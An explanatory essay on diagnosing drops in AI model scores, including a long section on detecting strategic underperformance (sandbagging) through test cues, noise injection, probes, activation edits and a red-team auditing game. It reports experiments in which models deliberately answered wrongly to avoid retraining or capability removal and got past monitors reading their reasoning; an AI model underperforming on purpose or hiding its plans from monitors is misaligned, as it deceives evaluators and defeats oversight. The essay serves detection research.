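The strongest evidence comes from running the same weights without the safeguards. Anthropic could do this because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share their weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with fallback in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. If the other attempts were unaffected, the success rate on attempts with fallback fell by about 18 percentage points (3.7 / 0.209). This estimate is rough because chance could account for part of the 3.7-point gap.

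In the example of the system whose score fell to 50%, a score of 80% without safeguards would suggest that the developer had imposed a limit. If the score stayed at 50%, the safeguards would not be the cause. The model might have lost the skill, learned to refuse, or started to underperform deliberately, and finding out which would require tests on the weights themselves.

The comparison works only if nothing else changes. A helpful-only model isn't a suitable substitute, because its extra training changes the weights as well as removing refusals. The tester also has to remove every hidden component, including any added weights, while keeping the ordinary system prompt and tools. If the score recovers after the tester removes a hidden prompt, they should read that prompt. It may have contained an instruction to give a weaker answer, or a cue that led the model to hold back on its own.

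Outsiders without special access can run this test only on open-weight models, by using the published weights without the host's classifiers and prompts.

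## Testing for strategic underperformance

If a model's score stays low after the developer has removed every limit it imposed, the model may lack the skill or may be deliberately underperforming. The wrong answers can be the same in both cases.

### What "strategic" means

Teun van der Weij and colleagues define sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) say a model underperforms if the capabilities it shows are meaningfully below the ones it has. They call the underperformance strategic if the developer or the model brought it about, and accidental otherwise. By this definition, the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 was sandbagging by the developer.

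Strategic and accidental underperformance may be the same inside the model. Suppose one company deliberately trains a model on wrong answers to chemistry questions so that the model will pass a safety test, and another company trains on the same wrong answers by mistake. Training adjusts the weights in the same way in both cases, so the two models could be identical, and no test of the models could show which company did it deliberately. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes other ways a model can come to underperform by accident. A failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge may only hide it, and training a model not to refuse may stop the open refusals but leave the model underperforming without saying so.

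One argument for keeping the word "strategic" in the definition of sandbagging is that intent affects what happens next. A model that scores low to avoid retraining may do the same on other tests, whereas an accidental fault should affect only tasks that resemble the faulty data. Another argument is that without the word, every older model would count as a sandbagger as soon as someone found a better way to prompt it. Both arguments seem right, and intent matters for deciding how to respond, but a test may detect only that the model has an unused skill, not whether it withheld that skill on purpose.

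Underperformance is also hard to establish. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that it is relative to a capability the evaluator may not know. After a drop, the investigator at least has the old score for comparison. But if the weights have changed, that score shows what the old snapshot could do, and the new one may have lost the skill.

### Whether current models do it unprompted

In most demonstrations, researchers told or trained the model to underperform. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how van der Weij and colleagues used a system prompt that ordered a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might be dangerous. The model did so, which shows that it can underperform selectively, but not that it has a propensity to do so without being asked.

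Other experiments give the model a reason to underperform without instructing it to. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues gave models mathematics questions and information that a model answering more than half correctly would not be deployed. Scores fell, and the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they needed to underperform. According to Tice and colleagues, this setting affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1.

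Tice and colleagues adapted the experiment for Mistral Large. They told the model in the system prompt to perform as well as possible, but the files it read included a note in which a developer wrote that a high score would prevent deployment. In the control condition, the developer wrote that a low score would prevent it. The model did worse with the first note, although it had not been told to.

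These results are limited evidence about unprompted behaviour in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the notes to produce the effect and made sure the model read them, and the models date from 2024. A model might also treat such a note as an indirect instruction and follow it. There is more recent evidence from the helpful-only variant of Fable 5, but Anthropic reported only that it sometimes considered underperforming.

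Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, compare research on AI scheming to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Nim seemed to sign appropriately until the researcher studying him reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him. Summerfield's team asks for proper control conditions and less language that assumes models have motives. They argue that the evidence up to mid-2025 was too weak for strong claims either way about whether models scheme.

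### Scores with and without signs of a test

If a model underperforms because it recognises a test, removing the signs of a test should raise its score. Suppose the coding agent's harness gained a line in April that mentions an evaluation. The investigator can run the same 500 tasks with that line, without it, and with a neutral line of the same length. If the agent solves 70% with the line and 80% in the other two conditions, the line caused the drop. The line might have made the model hold back, or it might have made the model answer more briefly.

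Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, shows how much the result can depend on the cue. Models read a file about the consequences of their score before they answered. One version said that a low score would lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities. A second, plain warning said this would happen after a high score. For the third version, another AI model repeatedly rewrote the warning to push the score as low as possible. On simple arithmetic, the models answered this many questions correctly:

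| Model | Low scores punished | Plain warning | Rewritten warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |

Across all three models and four subjects, the plain warning never lowered a score by more than 4.4 points. An evaluator who tried only that warning would have found little or nothing, so a negative result applies only to the cues tested. The large falls in the last column show that a determined attacker can make these models underperform, but they are poor evidence of what the models do on their own.

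Adding a cue that the model is being tested is easier than removing every such cue. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models were good at telling test transcripts from real conversations. A model may therefore recognise benchmark questions as a test even if the prompt never mentions one. Stored customer requests look more natural, but they differ from benchmark questions in difficulty, so difficulty alone may explain a gap between the two scores.

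*Propensities Please* measures whether a model would underperform under a stated threat. The model learns that it has answered ten questions correctly and that one more correct answer will lead to the removal of some of its abilities. A deliberate wrong answer shows a propensity to underperform, but it doesn't show that the model underperformed on any earlier test.

### Scores below chance

Clinicians use multiple-choice questions to find patients who fake memory loss. Someone who remembers nothing would have to guess, and would score about as well as chance. A patient who scores well below chance must know some of the right answers in order to avoid them.

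The same arithmetic works for a language model. Suppose a model gets 34 of 200 four-option questions right. Guessing would give 50 on average, so

z = (34 − 50) / √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ −2.6

A model that guesses would score this low only about once in 200 tests, so the result is fairly strong evidence against guessing, but it doesn't establish intent. GPT-4's 2.4% on the prime numbers was also far below chance, and it came from a change in the model's default answer. The evaluator should therefore spread the right answers evenly across the options and check both the answer key and the program that reads the answers.

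In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the method on three small open models, telling them to underperform on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below the 10% expected from guessing, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction, but when he told them to pick the least likely answer, their scores fell as low as 2.4%, so they could avoid right answers when the instruction was specific.

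The third model, Llama 3 8B, did follow the instruction to underperform, by favouring certain answer positions. It chose option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1% of the time. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which the options were rotated so that different text appeared beside each letter. The model chose E about half the time both before and after the rotation. It answered 72.1% of questions correctly when the rotation put the correct answer at E and 4.3% when it put the answer at A, compared with its normal accuracy of 38.0%.

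A model that always answers E scores about 10% if the right answers are evenly spread, so this habit pushes a score towards chance and not below it. An evaluator can detect the habit by measuring how evenly the answers are spread:

H = −Σ p_i ln(p_i) / ln(10)

where p_i is the share of answers at position i. H is 1 if the model uses all ten positions equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. For Llama 3 8B, it fell from 0.97 to 0.68 under the instruction to underperform.

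This sign comes from one small model given an explicit instruction, and Cacioli doesn't know how often other kinds of pressure would produce it in an honest model. His planned test of whether the model kept the same answer letter on individual questions was inconclusive. The evidence that the model prefers one answer position comes from the overall distribution of its answers.

Neither method would help with the coding agent. Its tasks have no fixed options, so they have no chance level, and a model that lowers its score from 80% to 70% stays far above chance on any test. Even among people who fake memory loss, scores below chance are rare. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* instead proposes a statistical test for deliberate underperformance in a sequence of scores, but its evidence comes from simulations of simple decision-makers, not language models.

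### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning sometimes contains a plan to fail. Chaudhary collected 2,419 questions that GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.3 70B answered correctly under the first note but incorrectly under the rewritten warning. In 2,402 of them, the reasoning showed signs of deliberate underperformance, and replacing it with the model's reasoning under the first note restored the correct answer.

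The replacement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the substituted reasoning had already reached the right answer and would probably have corrected many wrong answers whatever their cause. The paper's abstract also says that models underperformed without any trace of this in their reasoning, but the results include only three such cases.

A model may also reason about underperforming and then not do it. GPT-4o-mini was tested on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. On 78% of the questions it had answered correctly under the first note, its reasoning showed an intention to answer wrongly, but it then gave the right answer. In one case it wrote that it would select B to preserve itself, then submitted A, which was correct. An evaluator therefore has to compare the reasoning with the score.

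The absence of a stated plan to underperform is weak evidence that a model is trying its best. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often changed their answers because of a hint but mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of cases. Cacioli cites another in which a monitor read the reasoning of models told to underperform, and the models got past it in 16% to 36% of attempts.

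In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models that they had trained to deny a hidden behaviour. One type of model underperformed on mathematics questions in English but performed normally in other languages. The researchers asked each model directly about its behaviour and had another model judge from its reasoning whether the answer was a lie. The judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.82, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Cooney and colleagues say this figure is partly an artefact of using models whose reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour.

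### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a model's weights should damage its skills, so an honest model should rarely improve much. In a model that is holding back, the same changes may disrupt whatever suppresses the score before they destroy the skill. Tice and colleagues add a small random number to each weight, run the test, and repeat this at about 100 increasing noise levels with five different sets of random numbers. They then calculate the improvement ratio

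φ = m / b

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score at any noise level. If a model goes from 30% to 54%, φ is 1.8.

Across several models and tests, the ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models behaving normally and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models that underperformed because of a prompt or special training. For Mistral Large, it was 1.52 with the note that discouraged high scores and 1.08 with the control note. The method therefore worked in the one case where nobody had ordered the model to fail, though this was a single measurement.

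The method works better for large suppressions than for small ones. If noise restored the coding agent's score completely, from 70% to 80%, φ would be 1.14, a ratio that one normal model also reached. This is partly because m is the best of about 500 results, so chance alone can push the ratio above 1. An investigator should therefore compare φ with the ratio for an honest model on the same test. Running the test hundreds of times is also expensive for long agent tasks, and the tester must be able to change the weights.

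### Probes and edits of internal activity

Researchers can also use a probe, the kind of small detector Anthropic uses to screen Fable 5's traffic, to look for signs of deception. The usual probe is linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total counts as a sign of lying. Researchers train the probe on examples in which they told a model to be honest or dishonest.

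Deception that researchers ordered may look different inside the model from deception that came from training. Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and a detector based on the model's log probabilities. The detectors' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85 on models told to lie, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the 13 models trained to lie. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise concludes that probes vary between models and generalise poorly to other kinds of deception. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* that probes can react to fine-tuning itself.

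An edit to the internal state gives more direct evidence than a probe, because it tests whether the signal has any effect on the answer. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, made three small models underperform under certain conditions. They averaged each model's internal state when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v. They then changed the state h at a single layer to

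h′ = h + (t − h·v) v

where t is the average honest value along v. Everything else about the state stays the same. They measured success as the share of the lost accuracy that returned:

R = (edited − suppressed) / (honest − suppressed)

If a model's accuracy was 90% when honest, 30% when suppressed and 87.6% after the edit, R, the share of lost accuracy recovered, would be 96%, the median in the experiments. The edit restored the capability in 28 of 33 runs. It worked only when applied after the layers that encoded the signal to underperform and before the answer was determined.

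No single-layer edit worked on a fourth type of model, whose training had altered the internal state at many layers. A second method restored those models' scores, but it relied on a password that made them answer honestly. Both methods need examples of the model's honest behaviour, which an investigator may not have for a deployed model suspected of underperforming. If the drop began with a particular cue, prompts with and without that cue could provide the underperforming and honest examples.

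### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues ran a blind test of many of these methods. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were underperforming. Two were, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on security puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The red team could restore each model's full score with a secret trigger in the prompt, which showed that it still had the skill.

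The other three models were honest. Two had harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages, which the red team had added to test for false alarms. The third, Yew, was a copy of a small public model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked larger than it was.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It then had 80 more in which it could train them, without knowing how it had done in the first phase. At the end of each phase, it gave the probability that each model was underperforming:

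| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Of the five models, the blue team classified only Oak correctly in the first phase, without training, and only Cedar and Maple in the second, with training. Coin tosses would average two and a half correct. The team wrote in its first report that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The probabilities it gave may exaggerate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for an underperforming model and at most 50% for an honest one.

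Reading transcripts misled the testers about honest models. Yew repeated commands that had already failed, which seemed suspicious because Yew appeared to be a larger model, but was normal for a model as small as Yew. An automated reader flagged Baobab's 49.9% score on a science test as suspicious, partly because it was so close to half. The testers found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

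Prompting worked no better. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected gains. Honest models often improved as much as the underperforming ones, and different models responded to different prompts. An eight-point gain on the security puzzles helped the team suspect Oak, but that was its only correct accusation, and it made several false ones.

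The probes worked better than the team realised. Cedar's probe scores were clearly raised on many tasks, and after the game the researchers confirmed that they were lower when the trigger restored Cedar's performance. During the game, the team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, partly because double negatives also raised the scores. One useful check was to tell each model to underperform and see whether its probe score rose. Oak's didn't, so the team discarded that probe.

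Training gave the best evidence. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspected model on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and kept the version that scored highest on the whole test. One example should teach a model little about a subject, so a large gain suggests that the model already had the skill. After this training, Cedar scored higher than it did with its secret trigger.

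The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the security puzzles or train Yew at all. After the game, the researchers trained Oak on a single demonstration, which raised its puzzle score by about 35 points. The secret trigger raised the score by only 13, so the gain from training greatly overstated how much Oak had been holding back. Training Oak on other tasks did not change its puzzle score. Neither did training it to stop refusing requests, although that method had worked in some earlier studies.

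One demonstration restored every suppressed score, but it also raised the scores of some honest models. Baobab gained ten points on the science test, and the trusted small model used for comparison gained ten on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models rose to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration. Keeping the best of several trained versions also biases the scores upward somewhat.

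The researchers also tried adding noise after the game. The average improvement ratio was 1.09 on tasks where Cedar or Oak underperformed and 1.04 on tasks where they did well. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify an underperforming model. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. Cedar and Oak had some suspicious features, related to errors and hedging. But the strongest feature in the honest model they came from was about refusing unethical requests, even though that model had refused nothing.

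The game can't give a reliable error rate for any method, because it had only one blue team and five models. An earlier trial game with five simpler models went much better. The team identified one of the two underperforming models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. The main game was deliberately hard, so its result of two in five is weak evidence of how often testers would be wrong about an ordinary commercial model.

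Cedar and Oak may also differ from a model that develops this behaviour on its own. The red team directly trained them to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about whether to do it. If a model worked out its own strategy, the strategy might show in its reasoning or internal activity, which would make it easier to detect. The model might also resist training, which would make its skill harder to recover. Cedar and Oak came from the same base model, and all the tasks had clear right answers.

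### Why removal is easier than proof

An evaluator can remove underperformance by bringing out the skill, without knowing what suppressed it. Suppose an honest model gains ten points because the original prompt was poor, and another model gains ten because it stops holding back. Both new scores are better estimates of capability than the old ones, but to prove that the second model was underperforming strategically, the evaluator has to distinguish it from the first.

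Even a low rate of false alarms can make deliberate underperformance very hard to identify if few models do it. Suppose 5 of 100 models underperform on purpose, and training raises the scores of all five by at least ten points. If training does the same for a fifth of the 95 honest models, 24 models will show the gain, and 19 of them will be honest. A gain of this size therefore raises the probability that a model underperformed on purpose from 5% to about 21%, but the innocent explanation is still much more likely.

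Proof of intent would also require evidence about what the model was trying to achieve. Researchers can check a detector on models they have trained to underperform, because they know the secret trigger, but they have no such knowledge about a model they only suspect. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because showing that a model is lying requires first establishing that it believes something else, which is itself a form of lie detection. A model trained to underperform might instead have learned to give wrong answers as a reflex, without believing they are wrong.

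The most useful experiment for a drop between two snapshots is to train both on the same demonstration and test them on other tasks of the same kind. If the March snapshot rises from 80% to 83% and the April snapshot from 70% to 82%, the April snapshot still has nearly all of the old skill, and most of the drop came from how it used that skill. It might have been holding back, but it might also have been stopping too early or misreading the instructions, and the investigator can repair the drop without knowing which.

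If the April snapshot's score rises only to 73%, it becomes more likely that the model has lost the skill. This result is less conclusive than a recovery, because the demonstration may have been poor or the model may have resisted the training. Tice and colleagues suspect that naturally arising underperformance could be harder to train away than the kind researchers add by fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model could perform well on tasks it recognises as training and keep underperforming elsewhere. The tasks used to measure the recovery should therefore include some whose answers the model can't expect anyone to check easily.

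Training on demonstrations isn't always practical. Copying another model's solutions may disrupt a reasoning model's way of thinking, and for open-ended research there may be no correct solution to copy. Reinforcement learning can replace demonstrations if the tester can reliably judge the results, but it has nothing to reward if the model never produces a good answer. An outside customer can't try either method on a closed model unless the provider offers fine-tuning.

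## Combining the evidence when causes overlap

A single test rarely shows why a score fell. Even a full recovery after fine-tuning can have more than one explanation. An investigator has to compare the results of several tests with what each possible cause would produce, and allow for more than one cause acting at once.

### What each result can separate

The table shows the results to expect when only one cause is present. "Low" means the score stays near its level after the drop, and bold marks the results that best separate one cause from the others. For the last column, the investigator runs a copy of the current weights on a properly working server, with the old settings and prompt and no safeguards, and then fine-tunes it on a few correct solutions.

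| Cause | Onset | Where the drop appears | Tasks affected | Old tasks on today's system | Old snapshot, used today | Copy of today's weights, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Date of a release | Everywhere, after the rollout | Any | Low | **Recovers** | Recovers if the skill remains |
| Serving fault | Sudden, may come and go | **Some machines or platforms** | Any, sometimes only long ones | Low | Usually low | Fine before training |
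| Settings, prompt or harness | Date of a product update | **One product but not the API** | Any, often long ones | Low | Low | Fine before training |
| Developer's limit | Often a launch | Varies by product and account | **Restricted subjects** | Low on those subjects | Depends on which models it covers | Fine before training, except for trained refusals |
| Changed inputs | Often gradual | Wherever the work changed | New or harder types | **Recovers** | Low | May learn the new work |
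| Strategic underperformance | New weights or a new sign of a test | Wherever that sign appears | Perhaps only the subject of the test | Low if the sign remains | Recovers if new weights caused it | Usually recovers |

Strategic underperformance has no bold entry because new weights that preserve a skill but make the model use it badly could produce almost the same row. Removing signs that the model is being tested and checking whether the score rises gives better evidence about which of the two is the cause than anything in the table.

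The copy's score before training matters as much as its score afterwards. If the copy already solves 80% of the tasks before training, the weights still work, and the cause must be something that was missing when the copy ran, such as the production server, the new prompt or a classifier.

These patterns don't always hold, and a missing sign is weaker evidence than a present one. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 reports of silent errors in software that serves models. The most common symptom, at about 44%, was lower benchmark scores even though the text looked normal, so normal-looking text doesn't rule out a serving fault.

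The affected tasks are also weak evidence of whether the weights changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compares old and new versions of models on six benchmarks. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which questions the new version would start getting wrong, so customers need to run their own tasks on both versions.

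### An order for the tests

Cheap tests that can remove several causes should come first:

| Test | Cost | What it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Compare logs and regrade stored outputs | Staff time | A changed grader, and any change the logs would have recorded |
| Rerun the old tasks | One or more benchmark runs | Chance, then either changed inputs or nearly everything else |
| Send stored requests to the API and to a second platform | A few hundred requests each | The product, or faults confined to one platform |
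| Run the old snapshot | One benchmark run | New weights, if the score stays low |
| Restore settings, prompt and tools | One run per component, more for combinations | Components that make no difference |
| Run the weights on a reference server without safeguards | Special access | Serving faults and added limits, if the score stays low |
| Fine-tune, and test for signs of deliberate failure | Days of expert work and access to the weights | Loss of skill, if the score recovers |

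Rerunning the old tasks comes early because either result removes at least one cause.

When two tests look for different causes, it is better to start with the one that has the higher probability of success per hour. Suppose checking the settings takes two hours and has a 30% chance of finding the cause, while a fine-tuning experiment takes 100 hours and has a 1% chance. Starting with the settings takes 2 + 0.7 × 100 = 72 hours on average, and starting with fine-tuning takes about 102.

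Some evidence supports checking settings early. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) classifies failures reported by people who run open models themselves. Of 239 cases in which a model ran but worked incorrectly, 63 came from a wrong configuration setting. The share may be lower for commercial services, whose engineers set up the same model for many customers.

You can also narrow the search by following a request along its path. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) applies the rule that if something changes while its direct causes stay the same, the process that produces it has changed. For the coding agent, different first requests on identical tasks suggest a change in the harness or the prompt. If the requests match but the distribution of responses has shifted, the served model has changed. If the finished code is the same but the marks differ, the grader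 has changed.

An investigator who finds one cause should keep looking for others. On 9 September 2025, Anthropic's status notice listed two bugs as resolved while the company kept looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Its full account eight days later described three bugs. InfoQ quotes the company's description of "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". The investigator should fix each confirmed fault and rerun the original test. If a score that fell from 80% to 68% recovers only to 76%, four percentage points still need an explanation.

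### When two changes share one drop

Suppose a company lowers its agent's default effort and also adds a length limit to the system prompt. It then tests all four combinations:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 80% | 78% |
| **Lower effort** | 76% | 68% |

Lower effort alone reduces the score by four points, and the new prompt alone reduces it by two. If the effects added up, the score with both changes would be 74%. It is 68%, so six of the twelve points are lost only when both changes are present. This could happen if an agent that thinks less before acting relies more on planning in its visible text, which the length limit cuts short.

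Both changes caused this drop, and the damage from each depends on the other, so there is no single cause. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article, the geneticist Lewontin (2006) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other's bricks, comparing the amounts of the two materials can't show how much of the wall each man built.

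Any attempt to divide the twelve points depends on which change the investigator counts first. Starting from the old system, lower effort costs four points and the prompt then costs eight. In the opposite order, the prompt costs two and lower effort costs ten. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, averages each change's cost over all possible orders:

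Effort: (4 + 10) / 2 = 7 points

Prompt: (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 points

The shares add up to the full twelve points, but they aren't enough to tell which change did more damage. The gap between the shares always equals the gap between the two middle scores, 78% and 76%. With 500 tasks and a chance flip rate of 12%, that two-point gap has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The six-point interaction is better established, with a standard error of about 2.2 points.

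Undoing one change at a time can make it look as if neither caused the drop. Suppose the effort setting and the prompt both changed, and either change alone would lower the score to 68%, as would the two together. Restoring only the old effort setting or only the old prompt would then leave the score at 68%. The investigator can avoid this error by restoring both at once, or by adding each change separately to the old system.

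### Shapley averages in practice

*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) used Shapley values to explain changes in data. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Haoran Zhang and colleagues then used them to explain drops in a model's performance. Their method divides the drop among the separate processes that generate the data, such as the one that determines patients' ages. They rarely have data in which only some of these processes have changed, so they reweight old examples to estimate how the model would have scored on such data.

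In one case, researchers trained a model on data from Midwestern US hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care, then tested it on data from Southern ones. They had removed some older patients from the training data to create a known shift. The method attributed 29.5% of the performance loss to age. When the researchers added data from older patients, the performance loss shrank by 36.6%. The Shapley share for age pointed to a useful repair but didn't measure how much that repair would help.

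*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to know which variables cause which and added confidence intervals, which matter when few recent results have been graded. A variable's share in this method measures how well a shift in that variable explains differences in performance change across groups, so it can't be read as the number of points lost. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to explain why a model's average prediction has moved, for example a bank's loan approval rate. It can show which groups of applicants are behind the change, but not whether the model became less accurate.

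An investigator can often test every combination of changes instead of estimating their combined effects. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) does this for language model agents by swapping their planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules in every combination. Each additional change doubles the number of runs, so two changes need four runs and seven need 128.

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components (tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) on a small Llama model. On questions that require several searches, a formula that only added up the components' separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in scores. Whether the agent had tools explained about 86% by itself, partly because agents without them also lacked the command for submitting an answer. The formula's good fit is therefore weak evidence that interactions among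 the other four components matter little.

Liu also reports effects that change sign depending on the agent's other components. Adding structured reasoning to an agent with only tools lowered its score by 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, while adding it to an agent with tools, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. Averaging the effects would hide the reversal. But these figures come from one run of 100 questions. In that run, the agent with all four components scored 0.254, but its average over ten runs was 0.170, so much of the reversal may have been chance.

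### Why an average is not a causal fact

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets a particular set of conditions for a fair division. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and two players who always contribute equally must receive equal shares. These conditions are an accounting convention and don't describe how effort and prompts affect an agent.

In the worked example, six points disappear only when both changes are present, and the rule assigns three to each change. Someone could instead divide those six in proportion to the drops each change causes alone, which are four and two points. The total shares would then be eight and four, which also add up to twelve. No experiment could show which division is right, because both are consistent with all four scores.

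*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) makes a related objection to using Shapley values to rank a model's inputs. It argues that the game-theory problem Shapley values solve doesn't match what people want from an explanation, and accepts the values only in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. The worked example avoids part of this problem because each of its four scores is a direct measurement of a real system, but the choice of how to divide the interaction between the causes is still arbitrary.

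The Shapley average is reasonable for ranking suspects because it treats every order alike and provides a summary, which methods such as the one in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) need when there are too many changes to list every combination. These advantages don't justify using it to predict the effect of a repair. From today's 68%, restoring high effort alone would gain ten points and restoring the old prompt alone would gain eight, while their Shapley shares are seven and five.

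Lewontin argued that biologists should study the whole relation between genes, environment and outcome, which he pictured as a table with an outcome for every combination. The table of four scores is the equivalent for the agent. Including it in a report lets readers see the interaction and choose the comparison that fits their decision.

### What a recovery does to the odds

To decide whether a particular cause is present, an investigator can use Bayes' rule, which combines an initial probability with the strength of new evidence. This is a separate problem from dividing the drop among interacting changes.

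Take strategic underperformance, with numbers chosen only for illustration. Before the test, the investigator gives it a probability of 1%. Fine-tuning restores the score 95% of the time if the model is underperforming strategically, and 40% of the time if it isn't. After a recovery, the probability is

(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.40) = 0.0095 / 0.4055 ≈ 2.3%

The recovery more than doubles the probability, but an innocent explanation is still far more likely.

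Reducing false alarms would help more than making the test more sensitive. Raising sensitivity from 95% to 100% would barely change the result, but if only 5% of the other drops recovered, a recovery would raise the probability to about 16%.

The starting probability also depends on what the investigator has already excluded. Suppose only one explanation can be true, and earlier tests have ruled out explanations that together had 90% of the initial probability. Strategic underperformance then rises from 1% to 10% before any fine-tuning, and the same recovery raises it to about 21%. The 40% figure may also need to change, because fine-tuning restores performance more often when the new weights contain an unused skill than it does for most other causes.

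A failed recovery is harder to interpret. With the same numbers, it would cut the probability of deliberate underperformance from 1% to less than 0.1%. But the 95% recovery rate is based on experience with models that researchers trained to underperform. If fine-tuning restored only half of the models that underperform for goals of their own, a failed recovery would lower the probability only to 0.8%.

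A different kind of test can add much more. Suppose the score also recovers when the investigator removes a line that mentions an evaluation, and that this recovery is 60% likely under strategic underperformance and 5% likely otherwise. Together with the recovery after fine-tuning, this result would raise the probability of strategic underperformance from the original 1% to about 22%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios this way is valid only if the two tests can go wrong independently. Fine-tuning twice on similar demonstrations, for example, would mostly repeat the same evidence.

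### What each position of access can establish

A customer of a closed model can replay old tasks to tell changed inputs from a changed system. If the provider still offers access to them, the customer can also compare the product with the API, different dated snapshots, and different cloud platforms. The customer usually can't tell a serving fault that affects every platform from an unannounced change of weights under the same model name. A hidden limit can also look identical to a model that holds back.

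Good logs make an outsider's evidence much stronger, though they rarely identify the mechanism. Stella Laurenzo audited Claude Code by counting tool calls and examining 17,871 blocks of the model's thinking, according to InfoQ. She documented a change in behaviour that Anthropic later traced to faults in its product, which she could not inspect.

Someone who uses an open-weight model through a host can do more to find the cause. They can run the published weights on a rented machine to check whether the drop comes from the model or the host's setup, and they can fine-tune the weights to look for unused skill. They still can't see which of the host's servers or settings is at fault.

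External evaluators who receive a version without safeguards can distinguish limits added by the safeguards from properties of the weights. Being allowed to train the model helps them further. In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the testers recognised the underperforming model Cedar only once they could train it. But evaluators who test a separate copy learn little about faults on the servers that customers use.

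The developer can separate the effects of weights, servers, settings, prompts and limits by restoring the earlier version of each, alone and in combination. It can't restore versions it didn't save, and even with full access to the weights, it can't tell from them whether a model failed on purpose.

### Records to keep before a drop

Most of these comparisons need material that nobody can recreate after the score has fallen. A customer should keep:

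- complete requests, including the system prompt, tool definitions, earlier turns and settings, with the harness version
- raw responses, with the time, token counts, model name and any refusal or fallback notice
- the result of each task, the agent's final files and the version of the grader
- several baseline runs, with the tasks and containers needed to repeat them
- repeated responses to a fixed set of prompts, with log probabilities if the service returns them.

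The developer also needs to record which server, software build, experimental settings and classifiers each request used. It should keep the old weights with a working copy of the serving software. Recording how much a healthy snapshot gains from fine-tuning would also be useful. Without that record, an investigator has to guess how often recovery happens for innocent reasons, and the Bayesian calculation depends heavily on that figure.

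If privacy rules bar a company from storing customers' text, it can still keep technical records, task labels, and the full conversations of users who agree to share them. Anthropic said that users who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the Claude Code faults.

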